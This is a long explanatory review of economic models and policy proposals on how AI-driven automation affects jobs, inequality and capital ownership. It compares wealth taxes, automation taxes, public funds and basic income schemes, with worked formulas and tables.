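Wossnig estimates that the right to collect this rent is worth about 2.2 years of the host country's output. A 2% wealth tax on that value would raise about 4.4% of output a year if the owner were a resident, but nothing if the owner lived abroad.

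The next table shows what other taxes collect. The levy applies to the value AI produces in the country, including the rent. The withholding tax takes part of the licence fee as it leaves the country, and the government divides the money equally among residents.

| Tax | Revenue, share of output | Wealth Gini | Foreign share of capital | Government's net worth, in years of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
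| None on AI or robots | 0.0% | 0.544 | 69% | 0.9 |
| 15% on income from robots | 1.5% | 0.540 | 64% | 1.5 |
| 10% levy on AI | 3.7% | 0.535 | 51% | 2.8 |
| 30% withholding tax, paid to residents | 4.0% | 0.506 | 40% | 0.9 |
| Robot tax and AI levy together | 5.2% | 0.531 | 48% | 3.2 |

If the rent isn't taxed, the foreign owner uses it to buy domestic shares and ends up with 69% of the country's capital. The rent drives this result. In another experiment with no rent, foreigners started with 60% of the capital, but their share fell below 5% even when the government didn't tax their profits, because domestic savers and the government bought most of the new shares.

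The 69% is an upper limit for a rent of this size, since the foreign owner in this version can't spend the rent on the host country's goods. When Wossnig let the owner take all of the rent as goods, the foreign share fell to zero. But domestic investment also fell, leaving the country with less capital and about 30% lower output.

Taxing the rent at its source is also harder in practice than in the table. A company can record its licence income in a low-tax country, and in the model this cuts the combined revenue of a levy and a withholding tax from 7.6% to 5.3% of output. Tax treaties usually cap withholding taxes well below 30%. The United States has threatened tariffs against countries with similar taxes on digital companies.

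Competition could shrink the rent without any tax. If free AI models became good enough to replace paid ones, foreign sellers could no longer charge much above cost, and foreign ownership would fall. But the government would then have no rent to tax for a basic income. Consumers could gain from lower prices, an effect largely missing from the model.

### Paying the money out or saving it

The withholding tax is the closest thing in the paper to a basic income funded by the gains from AI. It raises about as much as the levy, but the money goes directly to residents instead of the government. Paying the money out produces a Gini coefficient of 0.506, compared with 0.535 under the levy. Saving it under the levy leaves the government with net worth of 2.8 years of output, compared with 0.9 under the withholding tax. Part of the difference may come from how the government collects each tax.

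The withholding tax raises 4% of output, which would pay each resident £1,600 a year in a country with output of £40,000 per person. The UK scheme that Widerquist and Arndt costed pays each adult £8,040. Even if the government could take the whole AI rent without changing its size, each resident would get only £5,200.

Wossnig found that the rent could rise to about a quarter of output if AI companies gain more power over prices, and to nearly half if AI also takes over a larger share of production. It could also be smaller, because Wossnig based the estimate on general evidence about profit margins, and the leading AI companies were still losing money.

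A government that builds up a fund could later pay a basic income from its returns. With a 2% return, the fund in the main comparison, worth 5 to 7 years of output, could pay everyone 10% to 14% of output per person every year without shrinking. But in the version with an AI rent, the return on ordinary domestic shares eventually falls slightly below zero, so a fund that held only those shares would have no returns to pay out. To provide a lasting income, the fund would need to own part of the companies that receive the rent, or the government would have to keep taxing those companies.

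Wossnig recommends combining a levy on AI, a robot tax and a wealth tax, and saving the proceeds rather than paying all of them out. This favours public ownership over immediate help for households. The paper presents the choice as political because the model has no measure of welfare that could settle it.

### Unemployment added afterwards

In the basic model everyone has a job, and automation only lowers the share of output that goes to wages. Wossnig later added unemployment by treating part of the fall in the wage share as lost jobs. The least skilled workers in each group lose their jobs first, the remaining workers divide the same total wages, and the unemployed receive a benefit.

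The unemployment rate depends on how quickly new human tasks replace automated ones and on how much of the remaining loss becomes joblessness rather than lower pay. If new tasks roughly balance automation and a moderate part of the loss becomes joblessness, unemployment settles between 10% and 20% after a larger initial rise. If there are no new tasks and a large part of the loss becomes joblessness, unemployment approaches half the workforce. The share of the loss that becomes joblessness is the least certain number in the model, and raising it from 10% to 50% raises the unemployment rate by more than 20 percentage points.

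Benefits become harder to fund as wages fall, because the income tax raises less. A basic income funded by taxing wages would have the same problem. With income tax alone, the government's net worth settles at a low level. Adding the levy and the withholding tax raises it to more than twice yearly output.

Wossnig adds the job losses after working out how much the economy produces, so output is the same whether unemployment is 10% or 40%. The results therefore leave out the possibility that people who lose their jobs spend less and cause further job losses.

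### How much of this to believe

The 0.15 coefficient depends on an unusually easy transfer of ownership. The government accepts shares at book value rather than market value, so owners never have to sell in a falling market and nobody disputes a valuation. Wossnig acknowledges that a real tax would probably achieve less.

Inequality also depends on the assumed spread of returns. Without taxes, the Gini coefficient is about 0.44 if the standard deviation of returns is 3 percentage points instead of 5, and about 0.75 if it is 7. In Wossnig's sensitivity analysis, which varied eight assumptions over about 1,150 runs, this spread was also the main influence on inequality under a wealth tax. Avoidance and emigration appeared to matter much less.

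That analysis was small. It attributed about 5% or 6% of the variation in inequality to avoidance and a similar share to emigration, but another run of the same size gave values near 13%. The analysis varied only numbers such as the spread of returns, not the model's structure, so it couldn't test what would happen if output depended on demand or if share prices fell.

The treatment of work is also unclear. One passage describes basic income as slightly reducing work, based on the US trial, and another describes it as having no effect.

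The most reliable conclusion is that a country can't fund a basic income from AI wealth that its wealth tax doesn't reach. This follows from who owns the asset and where they live, regardless of the size of the rent. The need for adequate revenue is equally certain because it is simple arithmetic. A wealth tax plausibly reduces wealth inequality more than an income tax does, but Wossnig concedes that this result partly reflects how the model generates inequality. The sizes of the effects are much less certain.

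### Automation when spending limits output

Carvalho and Di Guilmi (2020), in *Technological unemployment and income inequality*, studied automation in a demand-led economy that never reaches full capacity. Their model, which Wossnig considers the closest earlier agent-based work, focuses on household debt rather than capital ownership.

A simpler version without automation, which Carvalho and Di Guilmi (2014), in *Income inequality and macroeconomic instability*, published first, shows how the debt arises. Workers try to keep up with the median worker, so someone with wage w and no savings spends

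(1 − s)w + η(m − w)

where m is the median wage, s is the share of income that people would otherwise save, and η measures the pressure to keep up. Suppose s and η are both 0.2 and the median wage is 100. A worker who earns 100 spends 80 and saves 20. One who earns 50 spends all of it. One who earns 30 spends 38 and has to borrow 8. Borrowing supports sales at first, but the borrowers then have to make interest payments. In this version, a higher minimum wage and smaller wage differences increased demand and made household debt more sustainable.

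The 2020 model applies its spending rule to unemployed workers as well, so job losses can push people further into debt. As this debt grows, it reduces consumption and can destabilise the whole economy. Inequality does more damage when a larger share of income goes to profits. Unemployment benefits reduce income inequality the most.

In Wossnig's model, public debt can grow without limit while production continues normally, but in the model by Carvalho and Di Guilmi, the economy collapses before public debt gets out of control. This suggests that cash payments could be more valuable than Wossnig's results imply, because they would help households keep spending without borrowing. However, Carvalho and Di Guilmi didn't require the government to balance its budget, so their model can't show whether a tax could pay for this support.

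D’Alessandro, Distefano and colleagues (2025) come closer to testing the combination in *Exploring policy responses to labour-saving technologies*. They used a demand-led model of the French economy to simulate rapid technological change with a basic income, with guaranteed public jobs, and with shorter working hours at the same pay. The basic income reduced inequality substantially but unemployment only moderately, and it increased the government's deficit. Guaranteed jobs reduced unemployment more but also raised the deficit, while shorter hours lowered it. D’Alessandro and colleagues conclude that a wealth tax could help pay for these policies and reduce inequality further.

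A basic income does better in the French model than in Wossnig's main comparison, partly because extra spending can raise output and employment in the French model, as it can in the other demand-led models.

### A labour market where AI systems apply for jobs

Wossnig chooses in advance how much of the loss from automation becomes unemployment. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) instead derives job losses from hiring decisions. It simulates 300 people and 25 firms that each start with 8 positions. AI systems enter the market and apply for the same jobs as people. Firms hire the cheapest adequate applicant and choose a person if the cost is the same.

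People find openings slowly and make about one application per period. Each AI system applies to five firms, and a new one replaces any that a firm rejects. A firm also dismisses a worker if switching to AI would save more over 12 periods than the firing would cost. When AI costs 70% of the human wage, the saving is 12 × 0.3 = 3.6 wages, more than the firing cost of 2 wages.

How many jobs exist depends on how strongly sales respond to prices. The extra revenue from a firm's nth position is

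1.2 × (8/n)^(1/ε)

where ε is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If the human wage is 1, a twelfth position brings in 0.92 when ε is 1.5, and 1.14 when it is 8. Only in the second case is it worth hiring a twelfth person. An AI system that costs 0.7 would be worth hiring in both.

AI raises unemployment by 7.2 percentage points at an elasticity of 1.5, 4.1 points at 2, 0.7 points at 4, and 0.3 points at 8. When sales respond strongly, firms create enough new positions for both people and AI. If firms can't add or remove positions, unemployment rises by 23.7 points.

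The effect of AI's cost is more surprising. These are the results at an elasticity of 2, averaged over 30 runs:

| Cost of AI, share of human wage | Rise in unemployment, percentage points | Dismissals per run | Total positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4.1 | 22 | 312 |
| 80% | 7.0 | 22 | 297 |
| 90% | 7.5 | 0 | 290 |
| 100% | 9.2 | 0 | 277 |

In this model, cheaper AI leads to more dismissals but less unemployment, because firms expand and most dismissed workers find new jobs. When AI costs as much as a person, firms dismiss nobody, but they expand less and AI fills many of the openings that people would have taken. The result hardly changes when each AI system applies to only one firm per period. A tax that made AI more expensive could therefore increase unemployment in the model, even though it reduced dismissals.

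Fofanah's simulation keeps wages fixed, but real workers might accept lower pay to compete with AI, so automation could reduce earnings more and employment less than the simulation shows. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI Widening the Wage Gap?*, let wages change and found that repeated AI shocks made wages more unequal, but they tested education subsidies rather than a basic income or a wealth tax.

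Fofanah's simulation has no government, so it doesn't show whether redistribution would protect jobs. In this model, job losses are smaller when sales respond more strongly to prices. A basic income could increase total spending without strengthening that response. It could also make unemployed people slower to accept low wages. Testing either effect would require adding household budgets, taxes and wages that can change to the hiring process.

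## Whether redistribution changes how much firms automate

In Fofanah's hiring simulation, firms compare the cost of an AI system with a wage, and the spending lost when people lose their jobs doesn't affect the decision. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) presents a mathematical model centered on that lost spending. A firm that replaces a worker keeps all of the saving, but the worker was also a customer of other firms, so rivals bear most of the lost sales. In the model, competing firms automate so much that they lower their own profits, and a basic income doesn't prevent this.

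### Why competing firms automate too much

The model has N identical firms that sell the same product. Each starts with one worker per task and chooses the share a of its tasks to hand over to AI. Four numbers describe the decision:

- s is the saving on each automated task, which is the wage w minus the cost c of the AI.
- k measures how quickly integration gets harder. Automating a share a costs ka²/2 for each task in the firm.
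- λ is the share of their income that workers spend on the firms' product.
- η is the share of lost wages that displaced workers get back through new jobs, benefits or other sources.

Each automated task therefore reduces spending on the product by

ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

All firms sell at the same price, so each loses ℓ/N in revenue. A firm that automates one more task saves s, loses ℓ/N and pays ka for the integration. It stops where these balance, at

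a = (s − ℓ/N) / k

If the firms acted together to maximise their total profit, they would count the whole loss and stop at (s − ℓ)/k. The excess is the difference:

ℓ(1 − 1/N) / k

A firm automates only if its saving exceeds its own part of the loss, which happens when N is above the threshold ℓ/s.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas use an example in which AI costs 30% of the wage, workers spend half their income on the product, and displaced workers get back 30% of their wages. With w and k both equal to 1, s is 0.7 and ℓ is 0.35.

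| Firms | Tasks automated | Excess, percentage points | Gain in profit, share of original wage bill | Workers' income, share of original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 0 | 6.1% | 76% |
| 2 | 52.5% | 17.5 | 4.6% | 63% |
| 7 | 65% | 30 | 1.6% | 55% |
| Very many | 70% | 35 | 0 | 51% |

A single firm bears the whole loss, so it automates the amount that maximizes its profit. With very many firms, competition eliminates the entire gain from automation. Firms automate only if their number exceeds a threshold, which is 0.5 in this example, so even a single firm automates. The threshold can prevent automation when AI is expensive. If AI cost 90% of the wage, the threshold would be 3.5, so three firms would automate nothing and four would automate about 1% of tasks.

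Foresight doesn't lead firms to automate less, because a firm loses the same revenue from its rivals' layoffs whatever it does. If five of the seven firms agreed to act together, they would automate 45% of their tasks, but the other two would still automate 65%. Each of the five would also earn more by breaking the agreement.

The model counts only money, so it may overstate the damage. It assumes AI does each task as well as a person, so output is the same in every row of the table and lower spending only reduces the price. Customers whose income comes from elsewhere get the same goods for less. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge a gain of this kind when they let AI produce more than people do. The basic version also assumes that owners spend nothing on the product. If they spent half their profits on it, the excess with seven firms would fall from 30 points to 26.

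Falling profits during mass layoffs would be one sign of the trap, since cost-cutting technology normally raises profits. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas write that job losses have not yet been large or fast enough to cause this.

### Payments to everyone and payments for losing a job

A basic income doesn't change the gain from automating one more task, because it raises spending and profits whether or not firms automate. Suppose a worker earns 100 and would get back 30 after losing the job, a loss of 70. With a basic income of 20, the worker's income would fall from 120 to 50, which is still a loss of 70.

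Payments that people receive only after losing a job raise η and reduce ℓ. The table applies the formulas to the example with seven firms.

| Policy | Tasks automated | Best for total profit | Excess, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 35% | 30 |
| Basic income | 65% | 35% | 30 |
| Displaced workers get back 65% of their wages | 67.5% | 52.5% | 15 |
| Basic income replaces benefits worth 20% of wages | 63.6% | 25% | 38.6 |
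| Tax of 0.30 on each automated task | 35% | 35% | 0 |

More generous support for displaced workers halves excess automation, even though firms automate slightly more than before. The excess shrinks because each layoff reduces sales by less, which makes more automation worthwhile. A basic income that replaced unemployment benefits would have the opposite effect, because people would lose more income when they lost their jobs.

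Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add that a basic income might make the problem worse by attracting new firms, since the excess grows with the number of firms. The effect is small in this example, where doubling the number of firms from 7 to 14 raises the excess from 30 points to 32.5.

### A tax on each automated task

A tax corrects the excess if it charges each firm for the loss it causes to its rivals:

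ℓ(1 − 1/N) = 0.35 × 6/7 = 0.30

Economists call this a Pigouvian tax. The firm now gains 0.7 − 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.35 on an automated task before integration costs, so it stops automating at 35% of tasks. The tax raises 10.5% of the original wage bill. A government could pay this money out as a basic income without reversing the tax's effect on automation, or spend it on retraining, which would raise η and reduce the tax needed later.

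To tax automation, the tax authority would have to measure how many tasks each firm has automated, and firms could move the work abroad. The benefit of the tax also depends on the assumption that output is fixed. In Fofanah's simulation, more expensive AI raised unemployment because firms expanded less. The tax is more likely to help in industries where lower prices bring in few new customers.

### Whether a wealth tax slows automation

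A tax on profits doesn't change how much a firm automates in the model. If the government takes 25% of profit, the firm keeps 75% however much it automates, so the level of automation that maximises profit before tax also maximises it after tax.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's reasoning also applies in part to a wealth tax, though they don't analyse one. A company's shares are worth more when its expected profits are higher. An owner who pays 2% of the shares' value each year still prefers higher profits, so the tax by itself doesn't make replacing a worker less attractive.

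The reasoning fails when automation requires investment. Suppose replacing a worker takes equipment that costs four times the worker's annual wage and never wears out, plus running costs of 0.1 annual wages a year. Investors who want a 5% return need 0.2 annual wages a year on the equipment, so the AI costs 0.3 in total. To earn 5% after a 2% wealth tax, they need 0.28, which raises the total to 0.38. With seven firms, the tax lowers the share of tasks automated from 65% to 57%.

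That is about a quarter of the 30-point excess, and it is probably an upper limit, because foreign investors who don't pay the tax could supply the equipment at the old cost. A firm that rents AI from a foreign company would pay the same as before. A wealth tax also raises the cost of equipment that helps people do their jobs.

Funding a basic income with a wage tax could lead firms to automate more. The effective US tax rate is already 25.5% on labour and 5% on software and equipment, according to MIT Stone Center's *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (2026), which draws on work by Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo. A wage tax would widen this gap if employers paid part of it, but a wealth tax would not.

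### Santens's reply

Scott Santens, who campaigns for basic income, replied in Forward Future's *Economists Just Proved UBI Can't Stop AI Layoffs*. He accepts that the trap is real but objects that the model defines basic income as a constant, which by definition can't affect a firm's decision. He argues that a real basic income would raise η, because people could afford to retrain, wait for a better job or start a business. He adds that they might pay extra for things made by people, whereas the model treats work by people and by AI as identical.

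Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas write in the paper that their result "should not be read as a verdict on all UBI designs" and call basic income a complement to the automation tax. The abstract omits this limit, listing basic income among the policies that can't eliminate the excess and naming the automation tax as the only one that can.

The US trial gives little support to Santens's argument about η. Recipients spent slightly longer out of work and did not find better jobs. But most of them had not lost a job to AI, and three years may be too short to judge.

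A better argument for the same conclusion is that people usually spend a smaller share of each extra unit of income as their income rises. Suppose someone spends 90% of the first 20,000 of income and 60% of the rest. Losing a wage of 40,000 cuts their spending by 30,000 if they have no other income, but by 26,400 if they receive a basic income of 12,000 throughout. The basic income therefore reduces ℓ by 12%. The model excludes this effect because it assumes that workers always spend the same share of their income.

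Santens also argues for pairing a basic income with an automation tax, since the basic income would distribute the tax revenue. This is compatible with the model. In *A 4-Day Workweek, Medicare for All*, Santens (2026) also proposes letting firms avoid the tax by sharing their gains, for example through a "Displacement Dividend" for the workers they replace. A payment tied to job loss would raise η directly.

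### Why an equal payment can leave inequality unchanged

Even if a basic income doesn't slow automation, it could still spread its gains. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) compares policies for an economy where AI can do every valuable task. It finds that a basic income alone has no effect on inequality, which seems to contradict the falling Gini coefficients in the exchange models.

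The difference comes from the measure. Growiec and colleagues use the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Adding the same amount to every income moves the mean by that amount too, so the distances don't change. The Gini coefficient divides the gaps between people by the average income, which the payment raises. With three people who earn 20, 40 and 120:

| Policy | Incomes | Average | Variance | Gini |
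|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20, 40, 120 | 60 | 1,867 | 0.370 |
| Payment of 30, money from outside | 50, 70, 150 | 90 | 1,867 | 0.247 |
| 50% tax, nothing paid out | 10, 20, 60 | 30 | 467 | 0.370 |
| 50% tax funds the payment | 40, 50, 90 | 60 | 467 | 0.185 |

The tax alone reduces the variance, and the payment alone reduces the Gini coefficient. A basic income funded by a tax on the same population therefore reduces both, and the disagreement over whether the tax or the payment lowers inequality is only about how to measure inequality.

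Growiec and colleagues state the result for incomes divided by their mean, but for that measure it is wrong whenever the payment raises the mean. In the example, the payment alone lowers the variance of these relative incomes from 0.52 to 0.23. Growiec and colleagues say in a footnote that the Gini coefficient would change slightly, but in the example it falls by a third.

The practical conclusion still holds, because taxing capital reduces inequality more than taxing wages does. Capital is much more unequally distributed than the ability to work.

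### Tying the payment to output or capital

A fixed payment quickly becomes a smaller share of output in a fast-growing economy. If output is $60,000 per person, a payment of $12,000 equals 20% of it. After 30 years, that share falls to 11% with 2% annual growth, and to about 1% with 10% annual growth, which some economists consider possible with advanced AI. Growiec and colleagues therefore suggest tying the payment to total output or to capital.

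Whether a basic income is tied to capital income or to total output matters if automation shifts income from workers to owners. If the government pays out a quarter of all capital income, and capital's share of output rises from 40% to 80%, the payment rises from 10% to 20% of output. A payment tied to output would stay at 10%. Tax revenue has to keep pace with the payment, but a wage tax at a fixed rate would raise a shrinking share of output. A flat wealth tax paid out equally, as in the exchange models, keeps pace automatically, but people's incomes would fall whenever asset prices did.

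Growiec and colleagues also ask which kind of capital will earn the income. In their framework, production needs both physical equipment and instructions, which can come from people or AI. Once AI can do everything, income shifts to the owners of the equipment, because chips and robots remain scarce while software is easy to copy. A tax on the use of AI software could reduce inequality at first but would eventually raise almost nothing.

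This prediction depends on competition, whereas Wossnig's simulation assumes that owners of AI models permanently earn a rent of about 13% of output. If a few companies can keep charging far more than their costs, a tax on software or on the value of those companies would remain useful.

### How large a payment automated production could fund

Money from AI may first have to replace lost taxes on labour. These taxes supply two thirds of US federal revenue (Wenger, 2026, *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?*).

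Nayebi (2025), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, calculates how productive AI must become to fund a payment of $12,000 a year to every US adult, or 11% of GDP. The model fixes the share of tasks that machines can do at 42% and assumes that no new jobs appear. The budget balances when

b = Θ(1 − q) × R × γ^(1/σ)

Here b is the payment as a share of GDP, Θ is the share of AI profits that the government captures, and q is the share lost to operating costs. R is the share of GDP that automated capital earns before AI improves it, about 14% with Nayebi's numbers. γ is AI's productivity on automated tasks compared with earlier automation, and σ, set to 0.66, measures how easily tasks replace one another. Solving for γ gives the threshold:

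γ = (b / (Θ(1 − q)R))^σ

Nayebi sets q at 60%, based on estimates of OpenAI's costs. The last column of the table follows from the budget equation.

| Share captured | Payment, share of GDP | Threshold for γ | Income automated capital must earn, share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14.5%, the effective US corporate tax | 11% | 5.6 | 190% |
| 22%, the Norwegian rate | 11% | 4.2 | 125% |
| 29.7%, the Japanese rate | 11% | 3.5 | 93% |
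| 33% | 11% | 3.2 | 83% |
| 14.5% | 5% | 3.3 | 86% |

Nayebi concludes that raising public capture from about 15% to a third can replace a large improvement in AI. The last column supports the stronger conclusion that no improvement in AI could fund the full payment at the current US rate. Automated capital can't earn more than GDP, and in this model it reaches that limit when γ is about 3.6. Unless operating costs fell, the government would have to capture at least 27.5% of the profits to fund the payment.

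The case with one-third capture is possible but extreme. Workers' share of output falls from 86% to 17%. If labour taxes fell in proportion, US federal revenue would fall by more than half relative to GDP, and the calculation doesn't include anything to replace that money.

Revenue from a wealth tax depends on the value of capital rather than the income it earns. Capital in Nayebi's model is worth about 3.3 years of output, so a 3.4% tax on all of it would raise 11% of GDP even without better AI, if nobody changed their behavior in response. If the tax base shrank as quickly as it did among the richest Danes, the tax would raise only about half as much. AI would make the payment easier to fund by increasing the amount of capital or its market value.

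Monopoly also lowers Nayebi's threshold, because there is more profit to capture. In the layoff model, a monopolist automates less than competing firms. Neither result is a good argument for monopoly, because neither calculation includes the harm to customers. Nayebi gives the same warning about the threshold.

### Giving citizens shares in capital

A government could make everyone an owner of capital instead of taxing owners every year. Each person would receive an equal right to part of the income from capital, often through a public fund. Growiec and colleagues call this universal basic capital.

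In the short run, public ownership of capital can produce the same incomes as a tax on capital income. Suppose one household owns nothing and another owns capital worth 1,000, which earns 5%, or 50. A 30% tax on that income raises 15, enough to pay each household 7.5. If a public fund owned 30% of the capital instead, it would also earn 15 and pay each household 7.5. Either way, the households' incomes are 7.5 and 42.5.

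The two policies differ over time because the fund's income grows with profits, without a new decision about the payment, and citizens share in any losses. Growiec and colleagues expect the fund to lead to less tax evasion and less lobbying against the payment, though they describe this as speculation. They also argue that people must not be able to sell or accumulate their rights, because ownership could then become concentrated again, as it does in the exchange models.

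Santens suggests requiring public companies to issue new shares each year, equal to about 1.5% of their existing shares, and give them to a national fund. This is a wealth tax on shareholders that companies pay in new shares, so owners don't need cash and foreign shareholders can't escape it. If the fund kept all its shares, it would own 14% of these companies after ten years and half after about 47.

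In *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026), Syed, Akarma and colleagues propose that companies with large public grants, contracts or computing support hand over 1% to 5% of their equity. They have not yet tested the design in a simulation. By Nayebi's numbers, a fund that relied on ownership alone would need to hold about a third of all automated capital to pay 11% of GDP, so stakes of this size could cover only a small part of that. Public ownership can still matter where taxes are low. Singapore's government, for example, can spend up to half of the expected long-run returns on its reserves.

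Shared ownership does little to slow automation in the layoff model. With seven firms, excess automation would fall from 30 points to 29 if workers received half of all profits, and to 26 if they received all of them. Workers would spend part of this income on other things, and each firm would still bear only a fraction of the sales losses it caused. A fund could have a larger effect if it controlled all seven firms and told them to maximise their joint profit, but the firms would then no longer be competitors.

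## Proposals to answer AI job losses with basic income and taxes on wealth

The more people have lost work to AI, the more urgently a country needs a new payment for them. No agency counts these people directly, so researchers rely on the reasons employers give for layoffs and on comparisons between jobs that AI can do and jobs it can't.

### What is known about job losses

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a US firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, tracks announced layoffs and the reasons employers give for them. In 2025, employers blamed AI for about 55,000 of 1.2 million announced job cuts, or less than 5%. This count can overstate or understate AI's role, because a company with weak sales may prefer to blame AI, while one that is replacing staff with AI may call it restructuring.

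The count also misses jobs that firms never fill. In Fofanah's hiring simulation, unemployment could rise even when firms dismissed nobody.

Employment studies can detect a drop in hiring. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used records from the largest US payroll company and found that, after late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. The comparison accounts for firms doing badly overall, but hiring in some exposed occupations, such as programming, may have dropped for other reasons. Some young people who would have worked in these occupations may also have found jobs elsewhere, so the figure doesn't measure total job losses.

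*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked Danish employment records to surveys of about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI. It found no significant effect of AI chatbots on earnings or hours. Effects on new graduates could still be large, even if the average worker notices no change.

Both studies are from 2025 and provide little evidence about newer AI systems. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) also thought that job losses had not yet been large or fast. The proposals below mostly respond to forecasts, such as the warning by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI firms to Fund Universal Income* (Hogg, 2026) reports this forecast alongside Amodei's policy ideas.

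### Who would pay and who would receive

Few proposals combine a true wealth tax with a payment to everyone. Most tax something else, or spend the money on something else.

| Proposal | Who pays | What they pay | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, 2021 | Large companies and landowners | 2.5% a year of company and land value | Every adult citizen |
| Amodei, 2026 | AI companies or investors | Company taxes or a higher capital gains tax | Much of the labour force, perhaps everyone |
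| Musk | The government | No tax named | Everyone |
| Reich, wealth tax option | Wealthy people | A tax on wealth | Users of childcare, elder care and healthcare |
| Sanders and Khanna, 2026 | Billionaires | 5% of net worth a year | Most people, once; then mainly public services |
| Sanders's AI fund, 2026 | Owners of AI companies | Half of their shares, once | Everyone, every year, and public services |
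| California's Proposition 40, 2026 | Billionaires | 5% of net worth, once | Mainly healthcare |

Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, set out the earliest of these plans in the essay *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021). Each year, companies above a certain size would hand over shares worth 2.5% of their market value, and landowners would pay 2.5% of the value of their land in cash. A national fund would distribute both to all adult citizens. Altman started from about $50 trillion of company value and $30 trillion of land, assumed that both would double in a decade, and subtracted 15% because the tax would lower their value. A 2.5% tax on the remaining $136 trillion would give each of 250 million adults about $13,600 a year, which Altman rounded to $13,500.

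Like the scheme in the exchange models, the plan taxes assets at a flat rate and pays everyone an equal amount. It isn't quite a wealth tax, because it doesn't subtract debts. Someone with land worth 300,000 and a mortgage of 250,000 would pay 7,500 a year, or 15% of the 50,000 left after subtracting the mortgage.

In 2026, Altman said that fixed cash payments alone would not be enough and argued for giving citizens a stake in AI through a public fund or "universal basic compute" (Knight, 2026, *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*). OpenAI also proposed a "public wealth fund" for every citizen. Income from shares or computing capacity would rise and fall with the AI industry, whereas a fixed payment would leave that risk with the government.

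Amodei argues that if AI permanently lowers the demand for labour by a large amount, governments will probably need "long-term income support for a significant fraction of the labor force". Amodei mentions a basic income as one way to provide it, funded by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the capital gains tax. Another option is universal capital accounts, which would give people assets instead of a regular payment. None of these requires a tax on wealth itself.

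Elon Musk predicts a "universal high income" in a future without poverty, where work is optional and people don't need to save. Mureithi describes this income as a government-funded payment. Musk's statements in Knight's article don't specify the amount or a tax to fund it.

Robert Reich, a former US labour secretary, lists three ways to share the gains from AI: wealth taxes that pay for care services, a fund that owns half of all AI shares and pays dividends to everyone, and a basic income funded by taxing the profits of the largest corporations. Spending the wealth tax on services could help poor households as much as paying it out in cash, but services would not add directly to anyone's savings, whereas equal payments do in the exchange models.

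Mureithi warns that technology leaders could use a guaranteed payment to win acceptance for automation while a few people keep the ownership and the gains. Whether that happens depends on which tax funds the payment, because a tax on wages or consumption would barely change who owns AI companies.

### A billionaire tax with a one-time payment

In the US Congress, the closest match to the combined policy is the Make Billionaires Pay Their Fair Share Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Ro Khanna announced on 2 March 2026. It would tax the net worth of the country's 938 billionaires at 5% a year. In the first year, the government would also pay $3,000 to every adult and child in households with incomes of $150,000 or less, according to Sanders's office (*Sanders and Khanna Introduce Legislation to Tax Billionaire Wealth*).

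This payment has an income limit and people receive it only once, so it is not a basic income. The tax would continue, but later revenue would go to healthcare, housing, childcare and teachers' pay. *The Make Billionaires Pay Their Fair Share Act*, the sponsors' summary from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, puts the payment's cost at $959 billion, about 22% of the $4.4 trillion the tax is supposed to raise over ten years. That cost implies about 320 million recipients, or 94% of the population, which seems high for a payment with an income limit.

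The tax would raise less than $400 billion in its first year, so the government would have to borrow roughly $590 billion to make the payment on time. The policy would therefore work at first more like the debt-funded payments in the demand-led models than the tax-funded ones, with a larger effect on spending and a greater risk of inflation.

The Senate referred the *Make Billionaires Pay Their Fair Share Act* to its Finance Committee on the day it was introduced, and had not voted on it a month later (Bill Sponsor, 2026).

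### From the tax base to a payment per person

Suppose the government paid all the revenue from this tax to everyone in equal shares, every year. Saez and Zucman (2026), economists who analysed the bill for Sanders, put billionaires' total wealth at $8,189 billion and assume that 10% of the tax is lost to evasion and avoidance. The first year's revenue is then

0.05 × $8,189 billion × 0.9 = $368.5 billion

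Divided among about 340 million people, this is $1,084 a year, or $90 a month. If the tax base were a fifth smaller, the payment would also be a fifth smaller:

0.05 × $6,551 billion × 0.9 = $294.8 billion, or $867 per person

Restoring the original payment would take a rate of 6.25%, if the higher rate didn't shrink the base further.

A loss of a fifth is moderate compared with some forecasts. Watson and Durante expect about 33% of the revenue to be lost instead of 10%. They wrote their paper, *How Much Revenue Would Senator Sanders’ Wealth Tax Proposal Really Raise?*, for the Tax Foundation, a US research group critical of wealth taxes. They also cite Kyle Pomerleau's projection that the tax would raise $2.3 trillion over ten years. The last row of the table scales the first year's revenue to match that projection.

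| Assumption | Revenue in the first year | Payment per person, a year | Payment per person, a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saez and Zucman | $368.5 billion | $1,084 | $90 |
| Base smaller by a fifth | $294.8 billion | $867 | $72 |
| Watson and Durante | about $274 billion | $807 | $67 |
| Pomerleau | about $193 billion | $567 | $47 |

Even the highest figure is about a tenth of the $1,000 a month that recipients in the US trial received. Paying everyone that much would cost about $4.1 trillion a year, or half of all billionaires' wealth. Altman's plan can offer larger payments because it taxes company shares and land no matter who owns them, a base almost 17 times as large.

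Accounts of the bill differ on whether the tax covers a billionaire's whole fortune or only the part above $1 billion. Watson and Durante describe a tax on the whole fortune, and Saez and Zucman calculate revenue that way. Congress Docket, an unofficial site that summarises bills, describes a tax on the excess only. Someone with $1.01 billion would owe $50.5 million if the whole fortune were taxed and $0.5 million if only the excess were. Taxing only the excess would reduce the annual payment per person to about $960, but it would remove a strong incentive to report a fortune just under $1 billion.

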